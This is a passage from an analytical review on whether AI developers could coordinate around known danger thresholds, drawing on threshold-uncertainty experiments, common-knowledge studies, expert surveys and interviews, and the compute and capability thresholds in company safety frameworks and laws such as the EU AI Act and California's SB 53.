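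The uncertainty also changed how the students used their proposals and pledges. When they knew the threshold and the loss, 83 percent proposed a total of exactly 150, and 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, the average proposal rose to 166, but 82 percent bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Only 29 percent proposed 200, the one total that guaranteed safety. Questionnaire answers suggest that students proposed less because they thought a lower total was more credible and so more likely to get others to contribute. They were using their statements to influence each other, whereas students who knew the threshold used them to agree on a plan.

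The questionnaire also supports von Wendt's point about traffic lights. Students trusted each other more when they knew the threshold, because each could see that the others had a strong incentive to do what they had said they would.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that a known threshold makes success "virtually assured" if people can communicate and avoiding the loss is cheap compared with the loss itself. This slightly overstates their result, because two of the ten groups with full information failed. In each, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. That failure rate is high when the harm is irreversible, though it may be acceptable in a negotiation that can resume next year.

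### How precise the line has to be

A range of 100 chips is very wide, so Barrett and Dannenberg next tested narrower ones. The dividing line is a range about 15.8 chips wide, so groups should be able to succeed with a threshold between 145 and 155 and should fail with one between 140 and 160. The study compares 500 students, of whom 300 were new and 200 were the students from the earlier experiment who faced the known threshold or the widest range.

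| Threshold | Average pot | Groups certain to be safe | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups with a threshold between 145 and 155 chips had a 30 to 80 percent chance of safety. When the range widened to between 140 and 160, no group had any chance, because even the best group collected only 139 chips.

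This strongly supports the model, because its numerical prediction could easily have been wrong. The groups facing 145–155 even had an extra difficulty. Safety required 155 chips, or 15.5 each, and nobody could buy half a chip, so some students had to buy more than others, with no way of settling who. But with only ten groups for each range, the difference between eight safe groups and four could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish how much harm a small amount of uncertainty does.

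The students' behaviour also changed less abruptly than the groups' results. The share of students who kept their pledges fell at every step, with no sudden drop at the dividing line. Even with a threshold between 140 and 160, a third of them bought 16 chips, their full share of the total that would guarantee safety. The groups' results collapsed because a pot of 117 chips gave no more protection than an empty one.

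Unlike the students, AI developers cannot make up for each other's lapses. If ten developers each keep their word 98 percent of the time, independently of each other, the chance that all ten do so is 82 percent, close to the eight groups in ten that succeeded with a known threshold. If each keeps its word only 80 percent of the time, as in the groups facing a threshold range of 145–155, the chance is 11 percent. Those groups did much better because other members made up the shortfall, and the average student bought slightly more than the average pledge. Without that help, developers would probably need a more precise threshold than the students did, or something besides the threshold to make them keep their word.

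Barrett and Dannenberg also reviewed earlier experiments, most of which had groups of five who could not communicate. In some of these, players took money from a shared stock of unknown size and got nothing if together they took too much. This is closer to the position of AI developers, who also decide how much to take rather than how much to give. Players who were less certain of the size of the stock overestimated it, took more, and expected others to take more. The experimenters attributed this to biases such as optimism. If developers share these biases, uncertainty about the danger will lead them to overestimate how far away it is, in addition to tempting them to leave restraint to others. However, the earlier experiments found a significant effect only when the uncertainty increased by a very large amount, and Barrett and Dannenberg's sharp drop came from a design with larger groups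 and open pledges.

Knowing that a threshold exists somewhere still helps, but not enough to keep a group from crossing it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, point to another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

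### Warnings that arrive partway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's students made one decision, and their information about the threshold never changed. Researchers may learn more about where AI becomes dangerous as developers approach that point, so cooperation might begin badly and then recover. Hurlstone and colleagues tested a similar possibility for the climate with 240 people, in groups of six, at the University of Western Australia.

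Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. After each round, players saw what everyone else had given. If the account ended below the threshold, each player lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, two-thirds of the uncertain groups received a surprise announcement that narrowed the range to either $84–$156 (70 percent narrower) or $108–$132 (90 percent narrower).

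| What the groups knew | Average total | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 3 of 10 |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 4 of 10 |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 7 of 10 |

Only the 90 percent cut raised contributions in the second half of the game well beyond what chance would explain. The increase from three successful groups to seven could be due to chance because there were so few groups. In a preprint of the study, Hurlstone and colleagues also calculated each group's chance of success given the range it faced at the end. These chances averaged 61 percent after the precise warning and 42 percent without any warning, a difference that could also be due to chance.

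Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 in total, or $22 per member, needed to be certain of safety.

The groups that received no warning failed for a different reason from Barrett and Dannenberg's students. In the paper's model, with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240, the best plan for the group was to contribute about $107 and accept a 56 percent chance of catastrophe, because more safety would have cost more than it was worth on average. Players who cared only about themselves would have contributed about $11 in total. The groups actually contributed $101 on average, very close to the best joint plan, so they mostly cooperated in taking a gamble. AI developers who trusted each other completely might take a similar gamble if the threshold could be almost anywhere and the systems below it were valuable enough.

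Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, later tested a warning that gave players a more precise threshold but also a higher one. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups for each version of the game. Players started with 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and again had ten rounds to contribute. Some groups began with an expected threshold of 100 tokens and learned halfway through that it was about 150.

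| What the groups knew | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | not needed |
| 50–150 throughout | 80% | not needed |
| 150 | nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 throughout | nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | about 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

Uncertainty did not lower contributions when the expected threshold was 100 tokens, contrary to the earlier experiments. Fewer groups reached 100 tokens when the threshold was uncertain, but the difference was only borderline significant. Hurlstone and colleagues think contributions probably stayed up because their range of possible thresholds was narrower than in earlier games with repeated rounds. In their model, the best joint plan was to contribute about 119 tokens under uncertainty, more than the 100 needed when the threshold was known, and groups broadly followed it. They proposed this explanation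 after seeing the result, but it fits the $101 in the previous experiment. The effect of uncertainty seems to depend on how wide the range is and how much safety costs.

The other surprise was that more than a third of the groups failed even though they knew from the beginning that they needed exactly 150 tokens. The payoffs help explain this. With a threshold of 100, a player who gives a fair share of 20 tokens keeps 20 if the group succeeds and 2 if it fails. With a threshold of 150, a player who gives 30 keeps 10 if the group succeeds and only 1 if it fails. A player who gives nothing and lets the group fail keeps 4 in either game. If each player chose once between giving a fair share and giving nothing, giving would be worthwhile at the threshold of 100 if there was at least an 11 percent chance that all the others would give their share. At the threshold of 150, the chance would have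 to be at least 33 percent. Knowing the threshold helps less when staying on the safe side of it is expensive, and for AI the expense depends on how profitable the forbidden systems look.

The mid-game warnings raised contributions sharply, but groups that received them were no more likely to reach 150 tokens than groups that had faced a threshold of 100 to 200 all along. This was partly because the warnings came late, when the limit on contributions allowed a group to add at most 100 tokens in the five remaining rounds. A group that had contributed 60 by then, roughly what the best joint plan required, needed 95 more to be certain of safety if the threshold was between 145 and 155. If the threshold was between 135 and 165, it needed 105, which was impossible. The players could still act on the warning, whereas a developer who learns that the danger was closer than expected may already have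 built the system.

A known intermediate target might be one remedy. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups had to reach an intermediate threshold by the middle of the game. Contributions rose as that deadline approached and then fell, but somewhat more groups went on to reach the final threshold. This modest effect gives some support to setting early thresholds well short of the danger, provided that missing one has a consequence people notice.

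### Public announcements

In all of these games, every player received the same information about the threshold and knew that the others had too. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the threshold from the effect of common knowledge, which von Wendt considered essential. Psychologists have studied common knowledge by itself, in games without a catastrophe.

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014), participants played butchers and bakers in an online market. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to work with a partner, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together could earn them more, but only if both chose it. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, 1,033 people took part in four experiments.

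The researchers varied what players knew about each other. Some knew that conditions favored cooperation but not whether their partner knew. Others got a message that also said their partner knew, and in some cases that their partner knew that they knew. The rest heard the news over a loudspeaker that both players could hear. Thomas said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15 percent tried to cooperate in the first situation, 50 percent in the second and 85 percent with the loudspeaker.

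A pair succeeds only if both partners try. If they decide independently, these rates mean that about 2, 25 and 72 percent of pairs would succeed, respectively. The large advantage of the public announcement supports the earlier case against confidential letters. The results also suggest that people cooperate more often than Rubinstein's email game predicts. Its strict reasoning would have led everyone without the loudspeaker to work alone, but half of those who knew that their partner knew tried to work together.

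In a larger group of ten developers, however, all ten would stop only about 20 percent of the time if each stopped with 85 percent probability. In the earlier illustration with a perfectly sharp line, a developer needed to be about 74 percent confident that each of the other nine would stop for stopping to be worthwhile. At 85 percent, every developer could therefore have good reason to stop, and the group would still usually fail.

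The butchers and bakers also had an easier problem than developers may have, because each earned more by cooperating if the other did too. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that in such cases people face "a knowledge problem rather than a motivation problem". Since the experiment gave everyone a motive to cooperate, it can't show which of these problems AI developers have.

The same limit applies to the work von Wendt cited. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) brings together studies of markets, innuendo, bystanders in emergencies, judgments about charity, embarrassment and moral condemnation. In all of them, people are sensitive to whether something is common knowledge or just known to each person, so the result is probably not specific to the hot dog market. But De Freitas and colleagues chose situations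 with the structure of a coordination game, so their evidence concerns how people coordinate once they want to.

People recognize common knowledge even though nobody can think through an infinite series of "she knows that he knows". De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people treat an event witnessed in public as grounds for assuming as many levels as they need. In one study, participants read about neighbours who saw a car crash in front of both of them, or about one neighbour who learned of it without the other's knowledge. In another, participants watched videos of security guards noticing a coffee spill. Participants then judged whether the characters had reason to hold beliefs about each other's beliefs at any depth, including depths too great to follow.

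When the characters had witnessed the event together, 63 percent of participants in the first study and 89.5 percent in the second said yes. This suggests that a single public announcement could create common knowledge, because the audience doesn't have to work out each level of what people know about each other's knowledge. But some participants also saw common knowledge where there was none. In the second study, 17.5 percent said yes even when each guard had seen the spill without knowing that the other had. Executives who privately recognize a danger may likewise assume too readily that their rivals recognize it. In a race between two companies, if both make this mistake, both will stop and each will turn out to be right about the other, but if only one makes it, that company will stop alone.

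A coffee spill also needs no interpretation. When an institute announces a danger, the announcement becomes common knowledge, but the danger itself does not if some listeners think the institute is wrong.

### From poker chips to AI developers

The threshold games made cooperation easier than it would be among AI companies, because a player's earnings didn't depend on finishing ahead of anyone else and a group's success left nobody worse off than a rival. These experiments therefore don't show whether a known threshold would restrain people who could gain a lasting advantage by crossing it.

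The stakes were also small, but this may matter less than it seems. In Barrett's model, only the ratio between costs and benefits matters, so multiplying them all by a billion changes nothing. That ratio favoured cooperation in the first experiment, where a student who knew the threshold and withheld a fair share of 15 chips gained about €5 and, if this made the group fail, lost €15. The ratio may be much less favourable for a company or a government. The experiment with a threshold of 150 tokens shows how quickly success can decline when restraint costs more, even if every other condition is favourable.

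The players were mostly in equal positions, too, except in an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues also describe. For the first three rounds, a computer made half of each group contribute the maximum and the other half contribute nothing, which left some players much richer than others. Without communication, the rich kept giving less. When players could make pledges, the rich promised to make up for the poor players' smaller means, the poor believed them, and far more groups avoided catastrophe. Communication can evidently overcome some inequality. But the rich players gained nothing by staying richer than the poor, whereas a leading AI developer may care most about protecting its lead.

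Participants in the experiments also did not have to check on each other, because a computer counted the chips and nobody could dispute the total or secretly take some back. AI developers would have to judge from tests and outside evidence whether a rival had stayed below the threshold, and a rival that had crossed it would have a strong reason to hide that.

The most favourable condition was that the players agreed about the danger. They all had the same range, knew that every value in it was equally likely, and had no reason to doubt that the loss would follow. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, uncertainty has also harmed cooperation in an experiment where players did not know how likely each value was, but even those players had the same information as one another. No player in these games thought the threshold was imaginary while another thought the group was about to cross it.

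## Surveys and interviews on whether experts agree about thresholds

AI developers have no experimenter to tell them where the danger threshold lies. Expert opinion is the nearest substitute, but developers can use it to locate the threshold only if the experts broadly agree.

### What 166 experts agreed on

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the first survey on the subject in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people: 268 members of a network of experts that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 AI researchers outside the network. In September and October 2024, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In a separate public consultation, 45 people answered open questions on the OECD's website.

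| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| *Most agreement* | |
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof, meaning regularly updated | 1.47 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
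| *Least agreement* | |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |

It is easy to agree that a threshold should be verifiable and up to date. None of the 98 statements specified an amount of computation, a capability or a probability of harm at which a developer should stop, so the survey couldn't show whether the experts would choose the same threshold.

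Respondents wanted panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people to set thresholds (1.08). They were neutral on governments setting outer bounds and companies choosing the individual thresholds (−0.03). They agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes (1.13). For example, they would use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards (1.21) and risk thresholds to inform decisions about its release (1.22).

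The respondents' answers about red lines look encouraging for von Wendt. They agreed that red lines should exist (1.01) and that a company whose system crosses one should pause development and deployment (1.27). But Schuett and colleagues defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround it, so a respondent who accepted the definition had little reason to oppose the pause. A stricter test of willingness to stop was the statement that, because risk estimates are so unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically rule out releasing a system. Its average rating was 0.00.

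Respondents were also only mildly in favour of expressing thresholds as numbers or ranges of numbers (0.62), and 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. This matters because a threshold worked in Barrett's model only when players knew its location quite precisely. Support was much stronger for thresholds that allow for uncertainty, for instance by adding a safety margin (1.38). A threshold with a margin needs a penalty for crossing it, and the same experts wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds.

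### Where the experts split

Respondents were most divided over whether some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute, a statement that averaged 0.28. The public consultation suggests that the dispute is narrower than it seems. There, 19 participants liked that a regulator can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, but 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. While 26 wanted other thresholds alongside compute thresholds, only 3 thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, and 4 strongly opposed them. Most participants who discussed compute thresholds could probably have accepted compute as a way of choosing which models to test.

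Companies might not accept even that. On average, private-sector respondents in the survey leaned slightly against using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), whereas other respondents favoured it (0.79). They were also less keen on notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). These gaps are large, but the comparison is weak because the private-sector averages reported by Schuett and colleagues are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 people. The named business participants included people at IBM and PwC as well as Google and Microsoft, so the private-sector group was not limited to the laboratories that would have to stop.

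The ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk all received similar, lukewarm support: asking experts (0.63), borrowing from other dangerous industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). These methods could give very different answers. A limit borrowed from aviation might forbid a system with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, while a cost-benefit analysis could allow it if the system was likely to cure several diseases.

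*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, describes a similar disagreement. Participants, who included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, pointed out that advanced AI keeps changing, has many uses and has caused few recorded accidents from which to calculate a risk. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a fair argument for starting early, but the accident data would still be missing. Participants also noticed that developers tend to set thresholds for the same dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI autonomy, though agreeing on which dangers to watch doesn't settle how much of each is too much.

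The number of thresholds was equally unsettled. Survey respondents wanted a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) but rejected a single limit, apparently because they wanted separate ones for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). About a third took no side or said they didn't know whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold or more than two. Separate limits make sense for a regulator, but developers trying to coordinate without a regulator would find a dozen limits much harder to treat as common knowledge than a single clear limit.

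### The specification problem

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives more detail on opinions about one red line, AI that can do AI research and so speed up its own improvement. It is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

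They were nonetheless divided over whether a red line would help. Both nonprofit researchers raised objections, as did current and former company researchers, so the doubts did not come only from people with a product to protect. The clearest difference by affiliation was over the danger itself. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive progress. Disagreement about whether the danger is coming will make it hard to agree on where to set a limit.

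A forecaster at a nonprofit described what Field and colleagues call the specification problem, which is that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger it stands for. Suppose governments agree that no AI may take over AI research without human approval. A developer can't tell from this rule whether its next model is allowed. AI already writes code for AI companies, and one interviewee said that even a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a machine, could count as self-improvement. To make the rule more concrete, the governments choose a test of 100 machine-learning tasks and forbid any model that solves more than 80 of them.

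With this test, everyone can tell which models exceed the threshold, but it can flag a model that isn't dangerous or miss one that is. A model might solve 85 tasks because it saw similar ones in training, but be useless at choosing which experiments to run. Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be harder for AI. Another model might solve only 75 tasks but speed up research dangerously when a company runs ten thousand copies of it continuously.

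The rule also gives developers a reason to make the test less informative. A company could leave the tested skills out of a model's training and let its other research abilities grow, so that the model solves 79 tasks and passes. This is an example of Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The surveyed experts agreed that this effect could affect thresholds (1.20). The governments could make the results easier to reproduce by specifying the tools, time and number of attempts allowed, but each added condition is another way for the test to differ from how the company uses the model in practice.

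*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Training compute, the computation needed to pre-train a language model, was an early yardstick for deciding which systems to regulate. The paper also warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests.

An exact score doesn't help von Wendt's proposal with the uncertainty that matters in Barrett's model, which is about where the danger begins. If it could begin anywhere between 60 and 100 tasks, everyone may be able to measure a score of 80 exactly and still have no idea whether 79 is safe. An inspector can check a limit of 80 and a court can punish a breach, but a developer at 80 has no more reason to fear that the next task will be dangerous than it had at 79.

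*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, recommends identifying definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable behaviour, then using case studies to shrink the gray area between them. Courts develop vague legal standards in much the same way. This approach works better for some dangers than others. The post treats self-replication as relatively easy to define because copying is an identifiable act. It suggests defining power-seeking as an action that gives a system a substantially greater capability to achieve its goals in future, which would cover an AI that buys its user a faster computer. Case studies could rule out such examples one by one, but courts usually get their cases from harm that has already happened, and some of the harms that red lines are meant to prevent may be irreversible.

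### A crude supervisor

The interviewees also worried about verification and enforcement. One company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to prove they were following such rules, and others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with a model able to speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use and only four expected a public release. If the first group is right, a company could cross the threshold without its rivals or the public knowing.

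This helps to explain why almost all of the interviewees favoured transparency, and why five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. They suggested measures such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. But transparency and red lines are complementary. A red line depends on this kind of information, and a report that a model has become dangerous achieves little if nobody has decided what should happen next.

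Perhaps the best defence of a crude threshold comes from a former company researcher, who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A wise supervisor would weigh each model's benefits against its dangers, but a company with billions at stake could hire clever people to argue its case, and might well choose the supervisor. A fixed rule will sometimes stop a harmless model, but it leaves no room to argue for an exception. Experts in the survey agreed strongly that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44), which supports this concern about company influence.

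The same rigidity makes timing difficult. Another former company researcher told Field and colleagues that setting thresholds too early could hold back beneficial work, while setting them too late would be useless. A current company researcher expected that AI might reach almost any threshold chosen today without much consequence, and that the threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. GPT-2 shows that this can happen. But by the time a threshold no longer looks silly, a company may already have built its business on AI that crosses it.

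The usual remedy is to let thresholds change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and asks policymakers to be ready to replace the metrics as well as adjust the numbers. But if officials can change a threshold whenever a company reaches it, they are no longer trustworthy supervisors. They could partly avoid this problem by keeping the acceptable level of risk fixed and revising only the tests used to estimate it. The experts in the survey gave only mild support to deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds in this way (0.54), and the private-sector respondents were neutral.

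### The consultations around the 2025 summit

Campaigners have also cited public opinion. The OECD post presents the consultations before the Paris summit and a poll of civil society organisations as part of a growing international consensus on red lines. The citizen consultation was much broader than this suggests. Titled *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good*, it had attracted 649 proposals and 121,325 votes from 11,661 people by November 2024. A parallel consultation gathered the views of more than 200 experts.

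*Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, the organisers' summary, lists "clear thresholds for AI oversight" among the results, along with a ranking of energy-efficient models and a task force on jobs. *Citizens and Experts Unite*, by The Future Society, the nonprofit that ran the expert consultation, lists much the same results. Neither gives a level for any threshold, and a threshold for oversight would not necessarily prohibit anything.

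For *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) had 44 organisations rank ten proposals just after the summit. A first place earned ten points, a second place nine, and so on. Legally binding red lines came top with an average of 7.25, ahead of independent audits with 6.52. The paper calls the support for binding measures overwhelming, but 7.25 points correspond to an average place between third and fourth. It also acknowledges that the sample is modest and can't represent all of civil society. The organisations chose to respond to a survey that circulated through campaigners' networks, and The Future Society, which helped to run it, argues for red lines itself.

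The wording of the winning proposal would have hidden disagreement even in a perfect sample. It was to prohibit "certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems incompatible with human rights obligations". An organisation that wanted to ban police face recognition and one that feared human extinction could both put it first without agreeing on any specific threshold.

The survey of experts was also slanted, because it never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied they were. Some participants questioned whether thresholds were suitable anyway. Even a perfectly representative average of expert opinion would be of limited use for predicting whether developers would show restraint, because in the earlier illustration the least worried developer determined the outcome for all ten. Knowing whether developers would respect a red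 line would require the opinions of the few people who decide what the leading companies build, and anonymous surveys don't show which answers are theirs.

Later work has not found agreement on thresholds. The Future Society brought 140 leaders and experts together in London in December 2025, and the agenda still included which red lines to establish. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds, although governments set this goal at the Seoul summit in 2024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still described intolerable-risk thresholds and red lines as an "emerging area".

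## How company policies and laws define their thresholds

Although experts have not agreed on where AI becomes dangerous, companies and legislators have already written thresholds into policies and laws. Companies put theirs in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards or halts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published a framework. For von Wendt's proposal, it matters how close these thresholds are to the point where danger begins.

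### From a harm to a test score

In principle, a developer or regulator sets a capability threshold in five steps. They choose a harm, decide how much risk of it is tolerable, work out which capability would push the risk above that level, pick a test score to represent that capability, and leave a margin for error.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for cyberattacks. They wanted a minimum threshold that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. Most of their inputs are their own estimates, which they offer only as illustrations, but the calculation shows what each step requires.

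The harm is the damage from cybercrime, which costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues based the tolerable level on California's AI safety law, SB 53, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. They asked whether a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This applies the figure more loosely than the law does, because the law counts single incidents and most cybercrime consists of many small ones.

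To connect capability with harm, they divided cybercrime into ten types of attack and calculated for each:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which would succeed and cause $4 million in harm each, for a total of $100 billion. They then supposed that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 5,000 more attempts, 60 percent of them successful, adding $12 billion. Across all ten types, the added harm depends greatly on who can use the model.

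| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the model itself | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's online service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

To get from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a company would have to limit dangerous users to about 1.5 percent of the access a public service gives them. The table is therefore a good reason not to judge a model by its capabilities alone, since whether a model is tolerable can depend on how many people can use it. However, the row for approved customers depends on guesses about how well companies can screen them, which nobody has yet measured.

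For the test score, Anterola and colleagues chose a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. A model crosses their floor if it ever completes the whole attack within 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. No model from before 2026 had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both crossed the floor.

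Everyone can easily see the difference between a model that never completes the attack and one that sometimes does, which is what a common threshold needs. But the score has little connection with the tolerable level of harm. On the same estimates, a model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, fifty times the tolerable amount, almost all of it by helping with phishing, simple malware and other common crimes. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the calculation ignores the help AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues reply that the first successful attacks justify the floor whatever the dollar figures turn out to be. This is a reasonable argument for taking notice at that point, but it means they chose the floor because it is easy to see, not because the risk becomes intolerable there.

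Their margin for error is also weaker than it looks. They count the floor as crossed only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so the rule has no effect. A safety margin should also guard against the opposite mistake. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row and passing as harmless. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 5 percent, a developer would need 59 failures in a row.

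Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a more conventional margin, setting "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to reach before it reaches what Google calls a critical capability level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, Google may move the threshold. A rival would therefore get less assurance from these thresholds than from fixed ones.

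### Compute thresholds in law

The sharpest thresholds now in use are the amounts of training compute in three laws.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report when releasing a model and report critical safety incidents; developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
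| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents |

All three thresholds trigger extra duties, but none forbids a developer to train or release a model above the figure. A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer can try to show that its model doesn't, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

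Training a typical language model takes roughly six times as many FLOP as the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore use about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than three times the European threshold but about a third of the threshold in California and New York. The tenfold gap between these thresholds suggests that neither marks a known point of danger.

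Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency as an example of normal progress in a footnote. At that pace, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far below the threshold in California and New York and barely above the one in Europe.

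Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses once it is running. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the limit in the simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A compute threshold can also miss specialised biology tools, which generally need much less training compute than the largest language models, even though some can help to design proteins and perhaps dangerous biological agents. Regulators can partly make up for these gaps by adding models below the threshold to those they regulate, but if the threshold were a red line, a developer could stay below it and still build the dangerous system.

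OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure closer to what a model can do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article from a Greek technology outlet, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a limit, and the limits could change as safety techniques improved. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations.

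Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. Unlike training compute, perplexity would fall when a developer found a more efficient method. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code that outsiders can't check. Until companies agree on the same text and measurement method, a limit of 8 could be common knowledge and still permit different things at different companies.

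### Turning vague wording into a number

Company policies on AI that speeds up AI research range from fairly exact to very vague. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one sign of a "Critical" capability is that a model produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, if research done by AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Google's threshold is only that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which could mean 20 percent faster or ten times as fast.

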